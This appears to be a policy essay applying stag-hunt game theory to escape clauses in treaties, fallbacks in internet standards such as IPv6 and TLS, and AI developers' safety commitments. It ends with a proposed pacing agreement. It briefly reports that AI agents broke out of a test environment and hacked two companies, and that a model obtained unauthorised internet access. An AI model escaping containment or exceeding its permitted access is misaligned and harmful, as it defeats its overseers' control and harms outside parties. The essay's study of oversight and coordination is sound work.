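Three major human rights treaties, including the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, have escape clauses that let a government suspend some rights in an emergency that threatens the nation. The covenant requires the government to report which rights it has suspended, why, and when it will restore them. Some protections, such as the ban on torture, still apply during the emergency, so a member that uses the clause falls back to a core set of obligations.

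*Emergency and Escape* (Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, 2011) analysed how these clauses were used between 1977 and 2007. It identified 1,193 cases in which a member had an emergency in a given year and could have suspended rights under a treaty. Members did so in only about 20 per cent of these cases. The odds that a government would use the clause roughly doubled if it was a stable democracy, and also if its courts could overrule the executive.

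Hafner-Burton and colleagues explain this by domestic accountability. A government that answers to voters and judges gains time by giving formal notice that its measures are lawful and temporary, but critics can then hold it to that notice. A government that need not fear voters or judges can simply violate the treaty. Unlike the penalty in the trade model, which other members impose, this one comes from a government's own citizens. An AI developer that used an escape clause would face a similar penalty only if regulators, staff or the public could check whether it had stayed within the terms of its notice.

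The study shows who uses the clauses, but not whether members respect rights more because the clauses exist. The historical record includes some abuse. Countries that had recently suspended rights were more likely to do so again, and Peru filed 264 notices, nearly half of the total. Five stable democracies with strong courts, including Britain and Israel, suspended rights for five or more years in a row, mostly in response to serious violence. Which countries suspend rights may also depend on the type of emergency. *Pandemic Pass?* reports that suspensions during the COVID-19 pandemic did not fit the earlier finding about democracies.

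Escape clauses also depend on someone being able to reject a false excuse. *The Breakdown of International Treaties* (2018) considers them as a way to win over a treaty's opponents, but warns that they may be impractical or hard to enforce.

### Do the agreements last?

Rosendorff and Milner's model predicts that agreements with a suitable escape clause will last longer, because a crisis no longer destroys them. There is much less evidence for this than there is on depth. Their examples illustrate the theory but do not test it, and the trade and human rights studies do not compare how long agreements last with and without escape clauses.

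Such a comparison would be difficult, partly because a treaty can end without having failed. Koremenos (2019) objects to measures of durability that leave out a treaty's intended length, and argues that an expiry date can make a commitment credible. A five-year agreement that everyone keeps for its full term has done better than a permanent one that collapses after ten years if the members broke it for most of that time.

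In *Never Let Me Go*, Huikuri and Shim (2024) argue that the strictness of exit clauses in investment agreements depends on how uncertain governments are about their domestic situation and how badly they need a binding commitment. Simply comparing the survival rates of agreements with strict and loose exit clauses could therefore mislead, as it could with arms control treaties.

Recent departures show why the type of exit matters. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The agreement has survived, but other members cannot rely on American participation for longer than the one-year notice period. The treaty that bans anti-personnel mines lets members leave but not temporarily suspend their obligations. Five European countries that felt threatened by Russia left it in 2025 and early 2026. A suspension clause might have kept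 them as members, though it would also have let them use mines in the situation the ban was meant for.

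## What have fallbacks done for the adoption of technical standards?

Technical standards are easier to study than treaties, because anyone can measure which computers use a new standard, while researchers can seldom tell from outside whether a treaty has changed what a government does. Nobody can force the internet's networks to adopt a standard, just as nobody can force states to join a treaty. Engineers have often let adopters fall back on the old standard.

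### Why early adopters hesitate

Adopting a standard can be a stag hunt. Suppose a network loses 3 units by adopting a new protocol and gains 10 units multiplied by the share of other networks that use it. The first network to adopt it ends up 3 units worse off, and one that adopts it when 20 per cent of the others have done so is still 1 unit worse off. Above 30 per cent, each new adopter comes out ahead, so the remaining networks have a reason to follow.

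An industry does not always get stuck below such a threshold. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) found that firms with identical preferences and complete information do not stay with an inferior standard, but firms with incomplete information can.

Engineers try to avoid the threshold by making a technology *incrementally deployable*, which means that it benefits even its first adopters. If the protocol in the example also gave each adopter 4 units immediately, whatever the others did, the first would gain a net 1 unit and nobody would need to wait. In the two-party game, this means that S is above P. With a low-regret commitment, S may still be slightly below P, so a party needs a little confidence in the others.

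In *On incremental deployability*, Avramopoulos (2018) defines the engineers' idea mathematically. Roughly, one state of a system is incrementally deployable against another if the parties that have to switch gain by switching. A Nash equilibrium is then a state against which no other state is incrementally deployable. A looser definition also allows switches that leave a party no worse off. Under that definition, the conditional vote he proposed leads to adoption in the long run from any starting point, because voting for adoption never makes a party worse off. He doubts that better software alone can make fundamental changes to the internet incrementally deployable, so he turned to votes and insurance.

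### The move to IPv6

Devices on the internet find each other by numerical addresses. Version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4) allows about 4 billion addresses, and by 1990 engineers could see that this would not be enough. In 1994 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, chose a successor, IPv6, with far more addresses but few other advantages. A device that has only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one that has only IPv4.

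APNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in Asia and the Pacific, describes the plan for moving from IPv4 to IPv6 in *How we measure* (2025). Everyone would run both protocols side by side and then switch off IPv4. Running both provided a fallback, without which the first network to move would have cut itself off from almost everyone else.

Even so, very little happened for more than a decade. APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024) describes how each group waited for another. Software developers saw no point in supporting IPv6 if computers did not, computer makers saw none if internet providers did not, and providers saw none if nobody would use it. Operating system makers eventually moved first, but computers running their systems often had to send IPv6 traffic through IPv4 networks. One common method of doing this failed for 20 to 30 per cent of connections, and another failed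 for about 40 per cent.

A website that switched on IPv6 before its competitors did risked losing visitors, because someone with a faulty IPv6 connection might wait many seconds for the page, blame the website and go to a competitor. On 8 June 2011 Google, Facebook, Yahoo and hundreds of other organisations switched on IPv6 together for 24 hours. None of them could lose many visitors to the others, because any problems would affect them all, and any losses would be limited to one day. The trial caused few problems, and on 6 June 2012 many of the same companies switched on IPv6 permanently.

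Engineers also made the fallback faster, with a rule called "Happy Eyeballs". A device looks up a website's address under both IPv4 and IPv6 at once and uses whichever answer arrives first, but gives IPv6 a head start, usually of 50 milliseconds. If the IPv6 connection is slow or broken, the device uses IPv4 and its owner notices nothing. This removes most of the loss a website would face from adopting IPv6 early.

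IPv6 use rose from 0.5 per cent in 2012 to 17.4 per cent at the start of 2018. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that the share of Google's users on IPv6, by Google's own count, first passed 50 per cent on 28 March 2026, with 73 per cent in France and 10 per cent in Spain. *Google hits 50% IPv6* (APNIC, 2026) gives a worldwide figure of 42 per cent, because APNIC weights each country by its number of internet users. IPv6's share of traffic can be much lower, and was about 10 per cent at a large exchange in Seattle, as the network engineer Bush (2026) pointed out in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*.

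### Did the fallback speed adoption or let the old protocol linger?

It probably did both. Hardly any website would have adopted IPv6 if that had meant giving up IPv4, and growth took off after the joint trial and launch. But other things changed at about the same time. The central pool of unused IPv4 addresses ran out in early 2011, and mobile operators began moving to 4G, which let them run both protocols without paying extra. Some of the largest later gains came from companies that benefited whatever others did. For example, Reliance Jio built a huge mobile network in India around IPv6, which can be cheaper for a new operator.

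The same fallback also protects networks that never adopt IPv6. As long as every important website keeps IPv4, a network that has only IPv4 loses almost nothing. In 2004 the IETF advised that every internet domain should have at least one name server reachable over IPv4, which *Measuring DNS over IPv6* (Huston, 2026) sums up as "Don't stop using IPv4 yet!" Networks that do adopt IPv6 have to maintain both systems until nearly everyone else has adopted it too.

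The original stag hunt shows how this can weaken a fallback. Suppose that running both protocols raises S from 0 to 4, but also lowers R from 9 to 8 because of the extra work and raises T from 7 to 7.5 because holdouts can still reach everyone. The critical belief then falls from 71 per cent to only 67 per cent, whereas it would fall to 33 per cent if only S changed.

Networks could also stay on IPv4 by using *network address translation* (NAT), which lets many devices share one IPv4 address. A network can install NAT without waiting for anyone else. By 2024 each IPv4 address served about seven devices on average. Networks that adopted IPv6 made it easier for others to stay on IPv4, because the adopters' traffic no longer used up IPv4 addresses. The price of an IPv4 address settled at $30 to $40 that year, with no sign of a scarcity premium.

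NAT probably delayed IPv6 more than running both protocols did, because it solved the problem that IPv6 was meant to solve. But it also kept the internet growing while IPv6 was not ready. Huston (2025), in *What's going on with IPv6?*, recalls that in the early 1990s nobody imagined the move to IPv6 would take more than five years. He extends the recent trend in a straight line and projects that the move will finish in 2045.

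A deadline for switching off IPv4 would have given holdouts a reason to adopt IPv6, but nobody had the authority to set one. The internet's forerunner, the ARPANET, did change protocols on a fixed date, 1 January 1983. It had only a few hundred computers, and the US Defense Department ran it.

### Origin checks and full path security

The internet consists of more than 75,000 networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. BGP has no built-in way to check these announcements, so a network can divert traffic meant for another, by mistake or on purpose.

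One defence checks the *origin* of a route. The holder of a block of addresses signs a statement naming the network allowed to announce it, and other networks can reject announcements of that block from anyone else. A network that starts checking is immediately safer from false routes to every signed address, even if no other network checks. Signing protects the signer only where others check, but it takes little effort.

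A more ambitious defence, BGPsec, secures the whole *path*. Every network on a route must add its own signature, so the route isn't fully secured if even one doesn't take part. If half of all networks have adopted BGPsec, independently of one another, only 6 per cent of routes that pass through four networks are secure from end to end. Even if nine in ten have adopted it, the figure is 66 per cent.

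A third scheme, ASPA, is a compromise. Each network publishes a signed list of the providers it buys connections from, so that others can reject implausible routes. It works even when some networks haven't adopted it, though it doesn't prove which path a route took. The figures in the table come from Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes*, Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues' *Beyond origin validation* (2026), and APNIC's *BGPsec* (2025).

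| Measure | Does it help a network that adopts alone? | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign route origins** | Only where others check | 67% of address blocks (July 2026) |
| **Check route origins** | Yes, for signed addresses | 36% of networks do not check; 12% have full protection |
| **Publish a list of providers (ASPA)** | Only where others check | 2.5% of networks (July 2026) |
| **Sign the full path (BGPsec)** | Hardly at all | No production use (May 2025) |

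Adoption broadly follows the benefit to early adopters, but it also depends on the risk of adopting. Checking helps a lone adopter more than signing does, yet fewer networks do it thoroughly. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) explains that operators sign first because the risk is low, and put off checking partly because they fear rejecting legitimate routes. ASPA adoption was about 0.5 per cent early in 2026, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026). That low figure partly reflects ASPA's age, since most networks could not publish a list until recently.

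Signing can also spread quickly when a few organisations control it. *China Rolls out the ROAs*, by the network monitoring company Kentik, reports that the share of Chinese routes that were signed rose from 4 to 81 per cent between April and July 2026, after the national registry began signing for the main carriers. Kentik also finds that routes which fail the check rarely reach more than a third of the internet, because many major networks reject them. This protects smaller networks that don't check routes, so they have less reason to start.

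Origin checks, the easier measure, leave gaps. Huston points out in *Why is Securing the Internet's Routing System so hard?* that an attacker can pass the check by putting the authorised network's number at the start of a false path. The checks also don't prevent failures unrelated to origins. On 20 May 2025, for example, one malformed message set off more than 150,000 routing updates within ten seconds and disrupted connections at Starlink and Disney, among others. Servillo and colleagues expect attackers to turn to such weaknesses when origin checks become more common, but concede that they may be overstating the risk because almost all these incidents could have been accidents.

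Origin checks might also have reduced the pressure for full path security, as a good fallback can. But this is probably not the main reason path security failed. Engineers proposed an earlier version in 2000, years before networks could sign route origins in the present system, and it was not adopted either. Servillo and colleagues conclude that "deployable beats optimal" in routing.

### When the fallback became the weakness

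Web browsers and websites encrypt what they send each other using protocols called SSL and, later, TLS. The two sides are supposed to use the newest version that both support. But some older websites dropped the connection when a browser offered a version they did not recognise, so browsers tried again with an older one. This kept old websites reachable and let browser makers introduce new versions without waiting for every site to support them.

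In October 2014 three Google researchers published POODLE, an attack on this fallback. An attacker on the same wireless network, for example, could block a browser's first attempts to connect. The browser would then try older versions until it reached SSL 3.0, which dated from 1996, even though both it and the server supported better encryption. A flaw in SSL 3.0 let the attacker work out secrets, such as the cookie that keeps a user logged in, one character at a time.

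Engineers first restricted the fallback. Under a new rule, a browser that retried with an older version had to mark the attempt as a retry. A website that supported a newer version would then refuse the retry, because incompatibility could not have caused the first attempt to fail. Browser makers soon dropped SSL 3.0 altogether, and the IETF prohibited it in June 2015.

An attacker can block an IPv6 connection in the same way, but the user loses little, because IPv4 works almost as well. Falling back is dangerous when the old option is much worse and an outsider can trigger the switch. BGPsec would have a similar problem while only some networks used it, because those networks would still have to accept unsigned routes. Servillo and colleagues describe research, based on a survey of 100 operators, which found that partial path security works well if networks prefer secure routes and much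 less well if they prefer short ones.

An AI pause that let members resume work whenever they suspected cheating would share the weakness that POODLE exploited. A company or government that wanted the pause to end could plant false evidence. Requiring members to report what they had detected and wait for an inspector to confirm it before resuming could guard against this, but the wait would leave an honest member exposed for longer if a rival really had cheated.

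### Committees, markets and a mixture

Parties may also agree that they need a common standard but disagree about which one. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) analyses this problem with a simple model in which each of two firms prefers its own design but would rather adopt the other's than end up with incompatible designs.

In a committee, the firms negotiate until one gives way, and neither commits to a design before then. In a market, either firm can commit irrevocably at any time and hope that the other follows, but they risk committing at once to different designs.

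An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose that in a market each firm has a 50 per cent chance of committing in any month. The average wait is about 1.3 months, but there is a one in three chance that both firms commit in the same month and end up with incompatible products. In a committee, suppose each firm has a 20 per cent chance of giving way in any month. If both give way at once, neither has built anything, so they can keep talking. Agreement takes about three months on average, but the firms do not end up with incompatible products.

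Farrell and Saloner found that the committee is slower but more likely to produce a common standard, and that it does better overall even when delay is costly. They also studied a mixture, in which firms negotiate but either can commit to a standard alone. The mixture did better than the committee because a firm can end a deadlock by moving first, and the other would rather follow than be incompatible. The more coordination matters compared with the disagreement over which standard to adopt, the more the mixture resembles an ordinary committee.

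*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes the IETF's informal motto, "rough consensus and running code", as reflecting a similar approach. The paper warns that there is little systematic evidence on which route to a standard works best in practice. In another model it describes, even a poorly informed neutral third party that can impose a standard when talks stall often does better than talks alone.

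For AI, the value of acting alone depends on the action. If developers agreed they needed a common test for dangerous capabilities but could not agree which to use, one of them could publish its own and start using it. Rivals might adopt that test rather than design another, and a standards body like those some people have proposed for AI could allow for this. But if talks about a pause stalled, the obvious way to act alone would be to keep training, which would give rivals a reason to do the same.

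### Why restraint is harder than compatibility

People rarely gain much by secretly breaking a technical standard. A network operator that falsely claimed to use IPv6 would gain almost nothing, and outsiders would soon find out. APNIC tests for IPv6 by placing 25 to 30 million online advertisements a day, each with a small script that tries to fetch a file over IPv6. An AI developer that secretly kept training during a pause could gain a great deal, and no comparable test exists to detect it. So when a fallback has helped a standard spread, that is only weak evidence that a similar fallback would sustain a pause.

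Another difference is that a protocol becomes more useful as more networks adopt it, while a pause in AI development can become more tempting to break as more developers join. Each developer that pauses may reduce the danger, but it also leaves fewer rivals for any developer that continues.

The evidence applies more directly to low-regret measures such as protecting models from theft, because a developer that only pretends to comply can still have its models stolen. Shared reports of dangerous model behaviour are more like signed routes, since they take little effort and become more useful as more developers act on them. An agreement could start with measures like these and add stricter ones later, provided the stricter ones would still be useful if one developer stayed out. BGPsec would not meet this condition, because it loses nearly all its value when one network on a path does not take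 part.

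## What fallbacks do today's AI commitments contain?

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Every version has included an exception in case the company's rivals are less careful, but Anthropic changed how that exception works in 2026.

### If a rival is less careful

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The company had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones, but the commitments applied until it did.

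Version 3.0 replaced this promise in February 2026 with two lists, which remain in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. One list in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains what the company expects to do whatever its rivals do. The other contains measures it thinks the whole industry should take, though it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to stay in line with these measures only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI, points out that some of them were unilateral commitments in the old policy.

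The two lists hardly differ for more familiar dangers. For example, Anthropic says it will keep its existing protections against people with basic technical training who want help making chemical or biological weapons, and it expects to meet the industry standard too. The lists differ much more once AI can replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive price, or doubles the pace of AI progress. (If models normally improve ninefold in a year, they would improve 81-fold at double the pace.) At that point, the industry list calls for a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by powerful states and the developer's own chief executive, could use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Acting alone, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and published reports with outside review.

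The conditional promises may matter soon. In November the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Anthropic says it made the change because it feared cooperating alone. It adds that a careful developer that fell behind would lose its ability to do safety research, but concedes that this has not happened yet.

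The old policy resembled an escape clause, and the new one a conditional commitment. Suppose two developers are each willing to keep strict safeguards if the other does. If both have escape clauses, both start with strict safeguards and neither has a reason to drop them. If both have only conditional commitments, each waits for evidence that the other has adopted strict safeguards before adopting them itself. Someone then has to get them started, such as an auditor who can tell each developer that the other is ready.

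OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 contained an escape clause that let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of the same year was closer to Anthropic's present position, since Google wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether the rest of the field adopted them.

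### Do these clauses start a downward spiral?

The argument for these clauses, as for escape clauses in treaties, is that a company can promise more if it knows it won't have to keep the promise alone. The risk is that companies judge each other's safeguards from the outside and have a commercial reason to underrate them. Suppose two developers both start with safeguards at a level of 100, and each believes the other's are 10 per cent weaker than they are. If they take turns lowering their safeguards to match the level they think the other has, the first drops to 90, the second to 81, and after six adjustments the level is 53, even though neither meant to be less careful than the other. If both must stay 5 per cent above what they think the rival does, the level after six adjustments is 71, so OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective would slow the decline but not prevent it. The decline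 would stop if an outsider measured both companies' safeguards correctly.

A clause that a company can invoke on weak evidence also works as an outside alternative. A company that wanted to press ahead could claim that a rival left it no choice, and it would then face less criticism, which would raise T. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that companies set themselves a speed limit, with an exception if keeping to it would put them behind a "demonstrably" less cautious competitor. The word "demonstrably" puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to speed up.

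In its charter, OpenAI makes a much more unusual promise to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project is safety-conscious, shares OpenAI's values and comes close to building AGI first (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A careful leader could then slow down near the end of the race without OpenAI overtaking it. In stag hunt terms, OpenAI is offering to raise its rival's S. But OpenAI has not defined which projects would qualify or how anyone would estimate the chance of success. Felstead doubts that OpenAI will ever act on the promise, so a leader would be unwise to rely on it when deciding whether to slow down.

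### Who slowed down in 2026?

In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the American government to support an international effort to control the speed of AI development. Axios reports that the signatories thought competitive pressure kept any company from slowing down alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped with the wording.

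Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, turned the idea into a plan on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
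3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed immediately to the first step, letting in evaluators, and made the other two depend on coordination. Letting them in is a low-regret commitment because they can catch dangerous behaviour at Anthropic even if no other company does the same. They would also make later promises to slow down easier to verify. Slowing down alone would not offer a company the same benefits.

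Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that rivals Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the plan by seven that evening. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, then dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their proposals were a bid to shape regulation in their own favour.

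OpenAI had already paused some training in July, after its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked two other companies. It delayed training its most powerful models again in September, after an internal model got unauthorised access to the internet. These delays show that a leading company can pause training on its own. They are weaker evidence of its willingness to cooperate, because a company whose model has just escaped has reasons to stop whatever its rivals do.

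Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model is a better test. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company put off the first stage of training until at least January, and that Amodei denied any incident had prompted this. The delay is at least six weeks, which Amodei called substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few" means three, six weeks is about half that gap.

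At the same time, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, the pause will last until the company gets better at detecting misuse, and more than 100 technical staff are moving from capabilities to safety and security work. Moving senior researchers is a more convincing signal than an essay because it slows the company down. But Anthropic can move them back, and Amodei describes the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

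Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, which suggests that companies may lose less by slowing down alone than they fear. One day's share price is weak evidence, however, since investors may have thought the delay too short to matter. Anthropic had also raised $81 billion on the stock market eleven days earlier. Like Jervis's well-fed hunter, it could take a risk that a company short of money might not have been able to take.

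Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded the same day with their own essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Proposing these measures does not by itself slow any developer down. It is too soon to tell whether any rival will match Anthropic's delay.

Amodei has long argued that good examples spread. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, S is higher because a company that adopts a practice alone is partly compensated with better staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but points out that Anthropic's wider strategy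 of trying to stay in front so that others will copy its standards also encourages them to race.

### How long a wait is long enough?

Amodei's November essay also outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and it would block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. It would also impose a waiting period (60 to 90 days, according to Parekh) before a company could use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Until there is such a law, Anthropic will wait 14 days, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security work.

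Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI will need six more generations to reach a critical level once it begins to improve itself. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

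Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days, which is much closer to that goal. But Amodei also thinks democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which he puts at six to twelve months at most. The longer waits could use up that whole lead.

The delay would be shorter than the wait, because older models could continue the research in the meantime. If they worked at half the speed of the new one, each wait would delay a company by half the length of the wait, and six waits would delay it by six to nine months in total. A twelve-month lead would be long enough to absorb this, but a six-month lead would not. A law could therefore remove much of American companies' fear of one another, but they would still fear China.

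The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days also roughly shows what Anthropic will do alone and what it wants others to do with it. Its position on stopping altogether has become less clear. In June the company said it expected to slow or pause if others verifiably did the same, but in November Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development in mid-January, about when its training delay could end.

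### The White House accord and the hotline

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord calls for companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control: the company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an independent outsider checks it again, and a committee of the board oversees all three.

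None of these layers depends on what the other signatories do. A company with good internal controls is less likely to have one of its models break into someone else's computers, and it benefits from that even if its rivals have none. The accord is therefore a low-regret commitment. It creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The signatories disagree with some of the president's advisers about what comes next. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. The accord leaves room for later laws, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. These meetings could become an industry standards body, but they could also give everyone a reason to delay legislation.

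Earlier voluntary measures have had mixed results. When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy, it noted that some companies had adopted protections against biological weapons similar to its own, and that California, New York and the European Union had begun to require developers to publish safety frameworks. But it admitted that its thresholds had not produced the agreement about AI risks it had hoped for. Modest commitments have so far led to stricter disclosure rules, but Anthropic has made its strictest promise of restraint conditional.

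Something similar happened with outside evaluators. Amodei proposed them on 12 September, the accord called for independent auditors 17 days later, and in November he proposed making embedded evaluators compulsory. The accord's version is weaker because an auditor who visits sees less than one who works inside the company. Several companies had just disclosed that their models had reached outside systems, so they might have accepted auditors without Anthropic's example. The accord's four layers do not include limits on speed, the second of Amodei's steps.

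A weak minimum standard does the most harm if it prevents anyone from adopting a stronger one. Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and Mowshowitz agrees. If Congress instead wrote the accord's four layers into law and barred states from going further, the same low-regret commitment would become a maximum.

The most concrete measure between governments is an incident hotline. The White House took steps in September to establish one with China, and Amodei welcomed it in a footnote to his November essay. A hotline could keep one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack or a breach, though it restrains neither side. A government loses little by having one if the other side never calls. Using it is harder, because reporting an accident reveals a weakness to a rival.

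The table sorts the main provisions by type. They include several low-regret commitments and very little protection for a company that slows down alone.

| Provision | Type | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's own safety plans** | Low-regret commitment | Little, since they do not depend on rivals |
| **Anthropic's promises that depend on rivals** | Conditional commitment | Raises S close to P, if it can check what rivals do |
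| **OpenAI's right to adjust safeguards (2025)** | Escape clause | Raises S, but also T if the company can abuse it |
| **OpenAI's promise to assist a rival** | Cooperator's protection | Raises the rival's S, if the rival believes it |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Low-regret commitment | Makes breaches easier to detect |
| **Anthropic's 14-day wait** | Low-regret commitment | Sets an example, but a small one |
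| **White House accord** | Low-regret commitment | Leaves the payoffs from slowing down much as they were |

### Could companies legally protect each other?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds of agreement without considering the reasons for them. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause in AI development has the same form.

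A company acting alone faces much less legal risk, since breaching Section 1 requires an agreement. This complicates Sacks's dare, because each company could lawfully decide to slow down but would have to do so without any assurance that the others would follow.

In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme for pausing after a failed safety test. Felstead assesses the legal risk of each.

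| Version | Antitrust risk | Protection against pausing alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Each developer decides for itself** | Low | Only public pressure on the others |
| **Developers sign an agreement** | High | Each promises to pause when another does |
| **Each signs a contract with the same auditor** | Lower than for a direct agreement, but uncertain | The auditor can require the others to pause |
| **A law requires the pause** | Largely disappears | Others must pause too, at least in that country |

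Without a law, more protection generally means more legal risk. Felstead notes that the features that make a pause work, such as binding promises, notices to rivals, verification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. Compensating a competitor for slowing down would probably be the riskiest, because a court could see it as paying a rival not to compete.

Good intentions may not be a defence against an antitrust claim. In a case about engineers who had banned competitive bidding, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition would endanger public safety. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, where the dangers are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But companies that lose antitrust cases can owe three times the damage they caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government chooses not to.

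Fear of litigation makes cooperation less likely even if the companies would win. Suppose the risk lowers the payoff of anyone who joins an agreement by 1 unit, whatever the others do. In the original stag hunt, R falls from 9 to 8 and S from 0 to −1, so the critical belief rises from 71 to 86 per cent. An outside alternative worth 1 would cause the same increase.

Felstead suggests that such fears may already have limited cooperation. In their 2025 joint safety evaluation, OpenAI and Anthropic used only models they had already released publicly. Testing unreleased models would probably have taught them more, but might have attracted more attention from regulators.

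Companies that cooperate already have some protection from antitrust liability. A federal law on joint research requires courts to weigh the benefits of qualifying projects and limits damages to the actual harm, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes that Congress extend the law to restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, provided they are public, temporary and open to review. Another law lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaching antitrust rules, and Congress could create a similar exemption for AI risks.

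Companies can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a specific plan before carrying it out. The department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, but have since opened an inquiry into the subject. A law requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds would be the simplest solution, though in June Felstead considered it the least likely in the near term.

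### A worked design for a pacing agreement

The following design assumes a law of this kind for American developers at or near the frontier. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests it may be good to start with American regulation rather than wait for an international agreement. The design has four parts and takes its waiting periods from Amodei.

Every developer accepts embedded evaluators, protects its models from theft, tests them for dangerous capabilities and waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to build the next. These duties form a floor that applies whatever the other developers do and remains in force if the rest of the agreement fails.

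The wait rises from 14 to 90 days when evaluators confirm both that a new model has passed an agreed level of capability and that every American developer within three months of the frontier is under evaluation and will face the same wait.

If evaluators confirm that a developer has broken the rules, the others may exit by returning to the 14-day wait after giving two weeks' notice. The exit lasts until the end of the year. The longer wait then applies again unless the evaluators find that the breach is continuing. A similar rule applies if a foreign developer comes too close to catching up with the leading developers.

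A developer that slows down first has some protection. It can count the voluntary delay towards its first long wait, and if the others don't slow down, the government compensates it for part of the loss.

To see how the parts work together, suppose two developers are both tempted to cheat, with T = 10 and the other payoffs as in the original game. Payoffs build up over a year. Evaluators discover a breach after a month, and the notice period extends the honest developer's exposure to six weeks. Six weeks of cheating gives the cheat a lasting lead, worth 1 unit to the cheat and a loss of 1 unit to its partner, and a longer breach has a proportionally larger effect.

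| Provisions | T | S | Critical belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 10 | 0 | None: holding back is always better |
| **Exit, but breaches take six months to discover** | 12.0 | −2.0 | None: holding back is always better |
| **Exit, and evaluators discover breaches in a month** | 6.6 | 3.4 | 41% |
| **The same, with 1 unit for the honest developer** | 6.6 | 4.4 | 21% |

The floor matters because it puts evaluators in place before anyone needs them, and without them the exit comes too late to help. The floor alone would not change the critical belief, because it adds the same amount to every payoff.

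The trigger is a conditional commitment, so it raises S to the level of P when another developer openly refuses to take part. As the table shows, a developer could still join and then cheat. The exit lowers T and raises S, and compensation raises S further. Credit for an earlier delay raises R for the developer that slowed first, but that developer gains nothing from it if the others never follow, so the design also needs compensation.

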